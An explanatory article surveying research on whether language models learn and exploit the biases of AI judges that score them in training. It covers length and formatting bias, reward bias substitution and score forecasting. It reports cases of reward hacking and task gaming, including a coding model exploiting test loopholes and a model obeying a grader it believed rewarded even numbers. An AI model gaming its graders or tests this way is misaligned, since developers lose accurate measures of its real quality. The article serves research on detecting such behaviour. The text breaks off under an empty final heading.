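# Whether language models can infer and exploit the preferences of the AI judges that score them, and why models differ

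## Policies, judges and what it means to model a judge

A large language model first learns to write by predicting how existing texts continue. In a second phase, called post-training, it writes its own answers and receives feedback on them. Much of this feedback comes from another language model, called the judge, which reads each answer and scores it. The model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Developers also use judges to test and rank finished models.

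Some of the mistakes judges make are systematic. For example, a judge may give long answers higher scores than they deserve. Researchers therefore ask whether a policy can infer what its judge rewards, whether it uses this to score higher through length, detail, style or false reassurance, and why some models do this more than others. These questions are hard to answer because a policy that has learned nothing about its judge can behave exactly like one that has.

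### Why models score other models

A computer can check some answers without a judge. It can compare a maths answer with an answer key, or check a program with unit tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare its output with the correct one. Training on such checks, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, has worked very well for mathematics and code. It is hard to apply to creative writing or everyday advice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can directly check the quality of an output in such areas.

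People could score such answers, but human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The number of answers is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues trained their policies for up to 1,200 steps on batches of 1,024, which comes to more than a million answers. Their more elaborate judges ran on four machines with eight processors each, as many as the training itself used.

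AI judges are now also used for tasks that a program could check. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes rule-based checkers for code and logic, a model that verifies answers in science and mathematics, and another judge for open-ended tasks. In a comparison over 450 training steps, training with the verifying model gave results 2.0% better on average than training with a standard rule-based maths checker.

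### Prompted judges and reward models

The simplest judge is an ordinary language model with written instructions. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, reprints a well-known set of instructions for comparing two answers. The judge must be impartial, weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a brief explanation, and then name a winner or declare a tie. It must not let the length or order of the answers influence its verdict. Rewarding detail conflicts somewhat with ignoring length, since a more detailed answer is usually longer. Developers also do not rely on the instruction about order. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites in pairs, runs every comparison twice with the sides swapped, because prompted judges have a known bias towards one position.

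A reward model needs training of its own. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and show it pairs of answers to the same prompt in which someone has marked the better one. Training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two scores translates into a probability:

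P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If they are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being the preferred one. If they differ by 0.5, the higher-scoring answer has a 62% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. As Lambert points out, only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The training data show which answers annotators chose but not why. If annotators tended to choose answers with an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, the reward model can learn to score tone and formatting, which is often easier than learning to score what they valued in the content.

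According to *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, a prompted judge can use the strongest available models and needs no training data, while a reward model trained on enough examples from the right domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run. Many systems fall in between. For example, the open-ended judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* is a language model, fine-tuned on preference pairs, that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. It penalizes length, and during its training the developers lowered its reward when it reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. Because the boundary is loose, "judge" here covers both prompted judges and reward models except where the difference matters.

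### How a score becomes training

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training a policy on scores. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm uses the group's average score as a baseline, making answers above it more probable and answers below it less probable, in proportion to their distance from it. The process then repeats with new prompts. PPO, an older method, estimates the baseline with a separate network, which GRPO does not need. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and had the judge grade each from 0 to 9. As the score, they used the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so two answers that would both have received a 7 could still get slightly different scores.

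This procedure gives the policy no information about who the judge is or why an answer scored well. It only uses the scores to update the policy's weights. A policy can therefore improve its score for thousands of steps without containing any information about the judge itself. Whether it learns such information anyway is an empirical question.

### Reward hacking and the gold evaluator

Reward hacking means gaining score from the judge without the improvement the score was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues explain it by the gap between the true objective, which nobody can fully observe, and the proxy used in its place during training. The two usually rise together early on. Strong optimization then moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that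 a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for cases where true quality falls. The broader definition above also covers a policy that raises its score by padding its answers without changing their quality.

Detecting reward hacking requires a gold evaluator, a second source of judgment that the policy never trains on. This can be an answer key, a human label or a stronger judge. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model. They trained smaller judges on data it had labelled, used those judges to train policies, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to held-out prompts. When the judges gave a grade directly, without reasoning first, the training score kept rising while the gold score began to fall, which is the standard sign of reward hacking. A gold evaluator's scores are only assumed to be correct,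 though, and other policies in the same study learned to fool gpt-oss-120b too.

The term "reward hacking" has a second common use. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a flawed training reward from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task set in its prompt. A model that has become flattering because its reward model overvalued flattery is an example of the first, and it may know nothing about any judge. A model that inserts "this response deserves a high score" into its text, knowing that a language model will grade it, is gaming the task. It is using information about its judge, and it may never have trained on a flawed reward.

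### Prediction, shaping and acting on a belief

Suppose that a policy's answers have grown longer over training and that its scores have risen. Three different claims might be true of it.

The first is **prediction**, the policy's ability to forecast the score a judge will give an answer. The policy's implicit judge model is whatever information inside it makes this possible. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no specific training for the task, could forecast an external judge's ratings well above chance after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Being able to forecast ratings does not determine what a policy will write.

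**Shaping** is the claim that training has moved the policy's outputs towards what the judge rewards without giving the policy any representation of the judge. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes this process as reward that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal patterns led to rewarded actions, and that a bundle of narrow habits can earn as much reward as a single drive to obtain reward. Such habits could include "close advice with a summary" and "add a second example", which don't refer to a judge.

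The third claim is that the policy **acts on a belief about the judge**. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, meaning that the model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a model from late in a training run had to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of data in its prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4. "Belief" here means information about the judge that, if changed, changes the output, and the term does not imply consciousness.

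A policy can fit more than one of these descriptions. It can also act on a belief without predicting well, since the belief may be false. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model may skip difficult tests purely out of habit, and a model that attends closely to its grader may behave well because it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

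### Two drafts and two judges

In a hypothetical case, a judge scores each draft by its true quality plus 0.5 points for every 100 words. Draft A is better written, but draft B is longer. The developers later replace this judge with one that subtracts 0.5 points for every 100 words instead.

| | Quality | Length | Score from first judge | Score from second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 7 | 100 words | 7.5 | 6.5 |
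| Draft B | 6 | 400 words | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The first judge gives the worse draft, B, the higher score. If both drafts are in the same GRPO group, the average score is 7.75, with B above it and A below, so training makes drafts like B more likely and drafts like A less likely. After enough rounds the policy writes B, which is reward hacking by the definition above.

Now the second judge takes over. A policy that has only been shaped by training keeps writing B, even if someone tells it about the change, and its score drops to 4.0. Only retraining will change what it writes, and retraining may be slow to start. If every draft in a group resembles B, they all score 4.0, so none is above average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce until something like A appears by chance. A policy that acts on its beliefs switches to A as soon as it learns of the new judge, without retraining. Under the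 first judge, the two policies wrote the same drafts and earned the same scores. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that this is why motives deserve attention even when they make no visible difference in training, because policies that behave the same in training can behave very differently in use.

A high score alone therefore does not show that a policy has an accurate implicit judge model. A policy could reach 8.0 under the first judge because it learned to write 400 words from its original training texts, before any judge scored it. It might also write a better short draft, with quality 7.5 in 100 words. Or it might act on a mistaken belief, such as that the judge rewards worked examples, and get the length bonus because examples take up space. Nor does a lower score show that a policy's judge model is inaccurate, since a policy that could forecast both scores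 perfectly might still write A and score 7.5.

### Telling the three apart

An experimenter can test for prediction by asking the policy to forecast scores and comparing the forecasts with the judge's actual scores. If the judge mostly rewards good answers, a policy that can recognize a good answer will forecast well even without information specific to that judge. Pairs like A and B remove this ambiguity because a policy that has information only about quality will pick A as the higher scorer, while one with information about the first judge's bias will pick B.

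If shaping explains a policy's behavior, changing the reward without informing the policy should leave its outputs the same at first, and they should drift only as training continues. To test whether the policy is acting on a belief about the judge, researchers can change that belief while leaving the reward history alone. Even then, it is weak evidence if the policy switches to short drafts after learning that the judge prefers them. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which learns of a grader's preference may infer that the user shares it, or may simply have the feature brought to its attention. They address this by setting the grader's preference against another party's, which also makes reward-seeking measurable. If the user wants a long draft, the judge rewards short ones, and the policy writes a short one, it is following the judge. The model's written reasoning is a poorer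 guide, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without stating it.

The clearest evidence that a model can understand an evaluator without exploiting it comes from programming. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used GRPO to train the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B against an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete set of tests served as the gold evaluator. At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and by what mechanism. Two other language models rated the replies. The model showed signs of being able to assess correctness around step 27, predict the tests' verdict around step 47, and reason about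 loopholes around step 103. Sustained hacking began only around step 164.

The model's reasoning about the hacks also changed. At step 40, it presented 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it presented only 14% as correct, and in 74% of cases it acknowledged that the output was wrong.

At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and rewarded the copy using the complete tests instead of the flawed ones. Hacking fell from 40% of answers to 3%. On about 73% of the known hacks, the copy still showed all three kinds of knowledge: that the solution failed, that the flawed tests would pass it, and why. When the researchers restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps. A policy that rarely hacks can therefore retain information about the evaluator's weak points.

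It is less clear whether the model was acting on beliefs. When Beigi and colleagues closed two loopholes and left one open, hacking moved to the open one. But nobody had told the model about the change, and the move took dozens of further training steps, so reinforcement of habits would produce the same pattern. A more direct test was to remove the patterns of internal activity that went with the three kinds of knowledge. This cut hacking by 26 percentage points and left ordinary coding accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.59 against 0.61. The information therefore probably affects what the model writes, although the intervention also produced more plain failures. The evaluator in these experiments was a test program with fixed rules, and a policy scored by a language model would have much vaguer regularities to learn.

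## Length, detail and style: what judges reward and how policies drift towards it

Length is the best-documented of these regularities. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark that helped to establish language models as judges, revealed a bias towards wordy answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 training studies by Singhal and colleagues and by Park and colleagues in which learned rewards rose with length and policies became verbose. This happened both with reward models and with direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate judge. Also in 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The adjustment estimates how often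 the model would win if both answers were equally long. These findings suggest that a policy can raise its scores by writing more, but measurements from 2026 show that this works on some judges and not on others.

### How judges respond to length

A longer answer often contains more information, so a judge that chooses it may be right. To separate length from content, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their original length without adding new facts. Five judges then compared each padded answer with the original. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards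 the shorter answer at −0.12.

Claude's score amounts to a net margin of six across 50 pairs, so the evidence that it prefers brevity is tentative. Llama's margin of 22 is much harder to attribute to chance. All five judges took content into account. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, each judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o therefore gave credit for length that carried information, but not for padding.

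*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of twelve AI judges and human annotators on five criteria, using 2,205 pairs of real answers in seven languages that differed in content as well as length. The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did. For overall quality, the gap between judges and annotators rose from close to zero when the lengths differed by less than a quarter to 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Several judges also favoured answers from their own model family.

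The gap also varied by judge and language. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 11.3 points more often than people did, while the small model Phi-4-mini chose it 2.0 points less often. On average, the judges chose it 8.9 points more often than people did in Norwegian and Spanish. In Hindi, where the annotators chose the longer answer 77% of the time, the judges chose it slightly less often. GPT-5 chose it 4.4 points less often than people did in English but 12.4 points more often in Spanish. The individual figures are rough, because some languages had fewer than 200 pairs and only one annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it.

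The two studies rank some judges in opposite orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured padded answers but exceeded the human rate on real ones by only 2.8 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 tended to disfavour padding and exceeded the human rate by 6.6. Both results can be true, because Claude may give little credit for filler but more credit than people do for the extra examples and explanations that make real answers long. If so, a policy would score higher with Claude by adding detail but not by making its sentences longer.

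Padding seldom leads a judge to choose an answer whose error it can detect. Li and colleagues gave seven judges pairs in which one answer contained a planted error, then padded the flawed answer to about twice its length. A judge passed if it chose the correct answer both with and without the padding. This was one of the study's tests, and on the full set of 2,092 questions, most judges scored above 90% on most of them. On 245 hard questions, the best and worst judges differed by 74.1 percentage points on the padding test. That gap overstates the effect of length, because the researchers picked questions that at least one judge got wrong, and a judge that chose the flawed answer even without the padding also failed.

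Length barely predicted the score in one study of answers about polymers, the long-chain molecules found in plastics. Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b score the answers from 1 to 7. For the three models they analysed, the correlation between length and score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Answers from their fine-tuned version of Phi-4 that received a 7 averaged 37 words, while those that received a 6 averaged 72. However, these figures compare answers to different questions. Easy questions may have short correct answers, so the judge might still favour the longer of two answers to the same question.

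Writing more therefore doesn't reliably raise scores across judges. A policy that padded its answers would score higher with Llama 3.3-70B, barely higher with GPT-4o and perhaps lower with Claude Sonnet 4. To do better, its implicit model of the judge would have to account for which judge is scoring, what kind of extra text that judge rewards and, in some cases, the language of the conversation.

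### Formatting

Judges agree more about formatting. Soumik gave the same five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. Four of the judges clearly favoured markdown. To check whether markdown was just easier to read, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it for 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict lowered Claude's bias score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. No method that Soumik tried reduced the length bias across all the judges.

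The table combines these results with the comparison of real answers by Mikhailov and colleagues.

| Judge | Padding (bias score) | Longer real answers (points above human rate) | Markdown (bias score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +9.9 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +2.8 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | not tested | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | not tested | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +6.6 | +0.68 |

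A policy can also learn to use one format even when the instructions require another. *RLAR* (2026), a study of reward systems for training on several tasks at once, describes three policies built on Qwen3-8B, each trained against a different reward model. One set of maths problems required the answer after four hash signs, and another required it in a box. All three policies learned to box every answer, and their scores on the first set fell to zero. The reward models had apparently failed to distinguish between the two instructions.

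### How policies drift

Policies in *RLAR* also became wordier under a language-model judge. Those trained on GPT-5's scores wrote answers 30% longer than those that got part of their reward from fixed rules. But in the multilingual comparison, GPT-5 was the judge that chose longer English answers less often than people did. The tasks differ, so the results do not contradict each other. They suggest that a judge's choices between ready-made answers are a poor guide to how a policy will change in training, because the policy then produces kinds of answer that no such comparison contains.

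*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) examined a drift of this kind. The policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, read part of an everyday conversation and wrote the next line. The same small model also judged each line by comparing it with the real reply in the dataset. It gave one score from 0 to 1 for how similar the two were in meaning, and another for how much of the real reply's information the new line contained. Training with GRPO and 16 attempts per conversation raised the total score to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the policy could reason before replying.

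Meanwhile, the policy got worse at imitating people. The average log-probability it assigned to the real replies fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 afterwards, and to −10.2 for the policy that reasoned first (values closer to zero mean the replies were more likely under the model). Two annotators also compared generated replies with real ones without knowing which was which. The original model won 36.5% of these comparisons, and the policies trained on the judge's scores won none.

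The policies had learned to write implausibly long and over-polite replies. They reaffirmed details of the conversation, asked needless questions, repeated recent lines word for word and put several alternative replies in brackets. The scoring criteria may explain much of this. A reply that lists several possibilities is more likely to contain the information in the real reply, and the completeness criterion gave no reason to deduct points for the rest. When Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared.

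All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training, although Gandhi and colleagues give no figures for the difference. The two judges had broadly agreed in an earlier check on 100 samples, where their scores correlated at more than 0.5 on both criteria, but they agreed less on the replies that training produced. The policy had moved towards the weaknesses of its own judge as well as towards what judges reward in general. Shaping alone could explain this, and the experiment did not test whether the policy could predict its judge or acted on a belief about it.

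Longer text can also be a by-product of another preference. In *CoRe* (2026), a language model rewrote search queries for a video service and was rewarded by a model that rates how well videos match a query. The rating model slightly favoured videos that shared words with the query. The policy learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant, which matched more of the videos that people had clicked. A cap on query length hid part of the problem, because the rating model read only the text before the cap and any text beyond it did not lower the reward.

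*Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) reports a similar drift in a model trained to rewrite search snippets so that an AI-written overview would favour them. Training exposed a length bias in the overview model. The reward rose more slowly after the researchers added a term to discourage length, so some of the earlier gain had probably come from length.

Repetition can increase too. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Qwen3-4B's score on a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training on a judge that applied written criteria, but fell to 7.52 with a curriculum that used pairwise comparisons. Some policies in that study also inserted stray symbols and non-English fragments into their stories, which would be hard to predict from known judge biases.

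### Reward bias substitution

Correcting one bias in a judge, for example by using a length penalty to counter a length bias, can push the policy towards another feature that the judge also overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues call this problem reward bias substitution. The new tricks that appeared in the dialogue experiment are an example of it.

Suppose the earlier hypothetical judge, which adds 0.5 points for every 100 words, also adds 0.8 points if an answer sounds certain. One answer includes caveats, while the other omits them and contains a mistake.

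| | Quality | Length | Certainty bonus | Original score | Score without length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 7 | 200 words | 0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Confident answer | 6.5 | 100 words | 0.8 | 7.8 | 7.3 |

The original judge scores the careful answer higher, so training reinforces it. After the developers remove the length bonus exactly, the confident answer scores higher, and training makes the policy's answers shorter, more certain and less accurate. The judge had always overvalued certainty, but the length bonus masked this because caveats make answers longer. Anyone who checked only answer length would conclude that the correction had worked.

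The size of the shift depends on how tightly training holds the policy to its starting point. Many methods charge the policy for moving away from the original model, which is known as a KL penalty. Under such a penalty, the best policy for a given score has a known form, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their analysis:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the original model's probability of writing answer y, R(y) is the score, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.2. Under the original judge, the best policy writes the careful answer about 2.7 times as often as the confident one. After the correction, it writes the confident answer about 4.5 times as often as the careful one. True quality does not appear in the formula, so when a correction makes one kind of answer less probable, the probability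 moves to whatever else scores well, good or bad.

Lamparth and colleagues produced the effect in real training, using GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words), with four runs at each setting. As the penalty increased, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the shift.

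Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models favour the confident tone that remains. That fits the rise in confidence, but the fall in accuracy is large by comparison, so something else may have contributed, such as answers becoming too short to include the right fact.

Standard tests of judges can miss this because they use a fixed set of answers, while the harm appears in the new answers that a policy learns to write for the corrected judge. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no test of this kind can reliably detect the problem. They constructed four cases with the same judge, correction and test data, varying only the starting policy. The correction succeeded in one case and succeeded with a side effect in another. In the other two, it moved the bias elsewhere or removed something useful.

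They also retested a published correction that had cut the average correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers when comparing answers to the same prompt, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

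### Copying instead of writing

Substitution also occurs when the unwanted feature is copying. Search assistants often write answers from retrieved passages, and developers want every claim to have support in those passages. One common reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model considers supported. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, point out that a policy can earn it by copying, since a passage nearly always supports its own sentences. According to human labels on one dataset, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves lacked support, against 1.9% of the copied ones. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, s_c is the support rate for those sentences and s_a is the rate for the rest, the reward is:

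R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

At these rates, an answer with no copied sentences scores 87.8% on average and one made entirely of copied sentences scores 98.1%, even though the model's own writing is no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, first with GRPO alone and then with each of two safeguards. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. "Empty" sentences are those that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column shows how many of the expected facts the answers contained.

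| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

In every run, the reward rose while the answers contained fewer of the expected facts. With GRPO alone, the policy copied a little and stopped. The KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The copying penalty reduced copying, but the policy declined almost two thirds of the questions.

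The scoring rules can explain why these policies wrote less while the dialogue policies wrote more. Adding a sentence can raise a completeness score and will rarely lower it, but if the checker rejects that sentence, the share of supported sentences falls.

Pham and colleagues had more success when they changed what they rewarded. Their method rewards a sentence only if the policy wrote it itself, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. The method also compares individual sentences, whereas GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, including the copied and empty parts. Across four models and five sets of questions, it cut the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Two language-model judges that compared whole answers rated its answers only as good as the original model's, but better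 than those of every other training method in the study.

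## Predicting a judge's scores without being trained against it

A policy that drifts towards what its judge rewards may still be unable to predict its next answer's score. Two studies from 2026 tested this ability by having language models forecast a judge's scores for their own answers, then comparing the forecasts with the real scores. Both report that some models forecast better than chance without training on the judge's scores. A model could do this by having information about that particular judge, by recognizing good answers in general, or by predicting a typical score every time.

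### Forecasting five scores at once

In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Qwen3-4B-Base answered open-ended requests and then predicted the scores that the judge, GPT-5.4, would give its answers. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The model's prompt defined these attributes and gave a few examples of the required format. GPT-5.4 saw the answers without the predictions, so the model could not raise its scores by predicting high ones.

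The study measures the accuracy of the forecasts with a quantity it calls calibration:

calibration = (1 − MAE / 9)²

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between forecast and score across the five attributes. Calibration is 1 if all five forecasts are right and 0 if each is off by the full 9 points. In one example, Qwen described the AK-47 rifle incorrectly and forecast scores of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. GPT-5.4 scored the answer 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4. The gaps of 6, 7, 0, 2 and 2 average 3.4, which gives a calibration of 0.39.

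Qwen's average calibration was 0.63 on the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of prompts and rated answers. On three sets of open-ended requests, it was 0.70 (AlpacaEval), 0.52 (Arena-Hard) and 0.50 (WildBench). These values correspond to errors of very roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points per attribute. On HelpSteer2, the judge's actual score was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five digits picked at random. According to the study, the ability to predict a judge's scores is largely present before any training for the task.

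### What a constant guess would score

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a policy could look well calibrated by always guessing the judge's average score, regardless of its own answer. If the judge's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 9, a policy that always guessed 5 would be off by 2.5 points on average. Its calibration would be at least 0.52, slightly above Qwen's results on Arena-Hard and WildBench.

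Real scores are seldom spread so evenly, and a constant guess does better when they cluster. If scores typically differed from their usual value by 1.5 points, a constant guess would reach about 0.69, close to Qwen's best result. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* reports neither this baseline nor the spread of GPT-5.4's scores needed to calculate it. This is a serious gap, because a policy might get about the headline range of 0.50 to 0.70 by predicting the same score regardless of its answers.

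The study notes that under a linear formula a model could collect most of the reward by predicting near the judge's mean, so its training method squares the formula to put more pressure on large errors. But with squaring, each additional point of error lowers calibration by less than the one before, from 0.21 for the first point to 0.11 for the fifth. Squaring therefore favours exact hits over hedged guesses, which helps when scores fall into two distant groups, but always guessing the same value is still a good strategy if most scores cluster around it. The 77% figure has a similar weakness, since a model that always favoured the same five digits would beat 50% whenever the judge used those digits more than the others.

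Some details suggest that Qwen's forecasts depended little on its answers. They were more accurate for middling scores than for very high or low ones, as expected from a policy that guesses near the average. The study prints two full examples, the rifle question and a request for help with a program that kept closing. Qwen forecast 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2 both times. Forecasting 5 for everything would have done better on each, with 0.54 against 0.39 for the rifle and 0.51 against 0.47 for the program. Two hand-picked examples are weak evidence about the average, but they show that very uninformative forecasts can produce a calibration near 0.5.

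In the replication, Llama-3-8B-Base was less well calibrated before training, scoring 0.50 on HelpSteer2 and 0.58 on AlpacaEval, but only 0.38 on Arena-Hard and 0.37 on WildBench. Random scores would get about 0.41 against a judge whose scores were evenly spread, so Llama's forecasts on the two harder sets may have been no better than chance. The likely reason is overconfidence, because GPT-5.4 rated these answers about 3 out of 9 on average for helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

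### What training on 160 prompts added

The researchers then trained both models with Self-Evaluation Elicitation, which alternates between two phases. In the first, GRPO rewards the policy for good answers (weighted 0.7) and accurate forecasts (weighted 0.3). In the second, the researchers take answers from the first phase, replace the policy's forecasts with the judge's actual scores, and train the policy to reproduce those scores. They train only on the score digits, so this phase does not directly train the policy to write different answers. They also sample evenly from low, middling and high scores, because a policy trained mostly on middling scores would learn to predict those.

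Fifteen rounds of this on 160 prompts improved calibration on every test set.

| Test set | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| WildBench | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

GRPO alone, with the same reward but about 5,000 prompts, helped less. It brought Qwen to 0.68 on HelpSteer2.

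The trained policy is less likely to be guessing the same score every time, because its forecasts stayed accurate when GPT-5.4 gave very high or very low scores, where a constant guess would fail. When asked about the program that kept closing, the trained Qwen wrote a mediocre answer and forecast scores of 5, 5, 7, 4 and 6. The judge gave it 5, 4, 8, 3 and 7.

Without the reinforcement learning updates, the model's calibration still rose to 0.70 on HelpSteer2 and 0.60 on WildBench, even though its answers were no better than the original model's and were worse on three of the four sets. Better answers could improve calibration by making optimistic forecasts more accurate, but this result rules them out as the main cause of the improvement.

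The study interprets these quick gains as a sign that training uncovered an ability the models already had. The evidence for this is weaker than the small number of prompts suggests, because the policy returned to the same prompts repeatedly and wrote eight answers each time. GPT-5.4 scored about 19,200 answers in all, which is enough feedback to learn a good deal about how a judge uses its scale. Each condition also had only one training run. The results show that a small model can learn to predict a judge's scores with fairly little training, but not how much of that ability it had at the start.

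### This judge's taste or quality in general

To check whether Qwen's gains carried over to other judges, the researchers had the same models' answers scored by two judges whose scores were not used in training. If Qwen had learned GPT-5.4's particular preferences, its forecasts should have improved most for GPT-5.4. The table shows how much Qwen's calibration rose for each judge.

| Test set | GPT-5.4 (used in training) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
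|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| AlpacaEval | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Arena-Hard | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| WildBench | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.10 |

On three of the four sets, training on GPT-5.4's scores improved forecasts of Claude's scores more than forecasts of GPT-5.4's own scores. Llama's calibration also improved for both new judges on every set. Most of what the policies learned was therefore not specific to one judge. They may have learned a general standard of quality, or simply to expect lower scores for weak answers.

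Transfer between judges cannot show that this standard is free of bias, though. Judges share some biases, such as the preference for markdown that Soumik measured in four of five judges. A policy that had learned to expect higher scores for bullet points would also forecast several judges well. In addition, two of the five attributes, complexity and verbosity, mostly describe the answer, so a policy can forecast them from its own text without knowing what any judge prefers.

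### Forecasting a grade before answering

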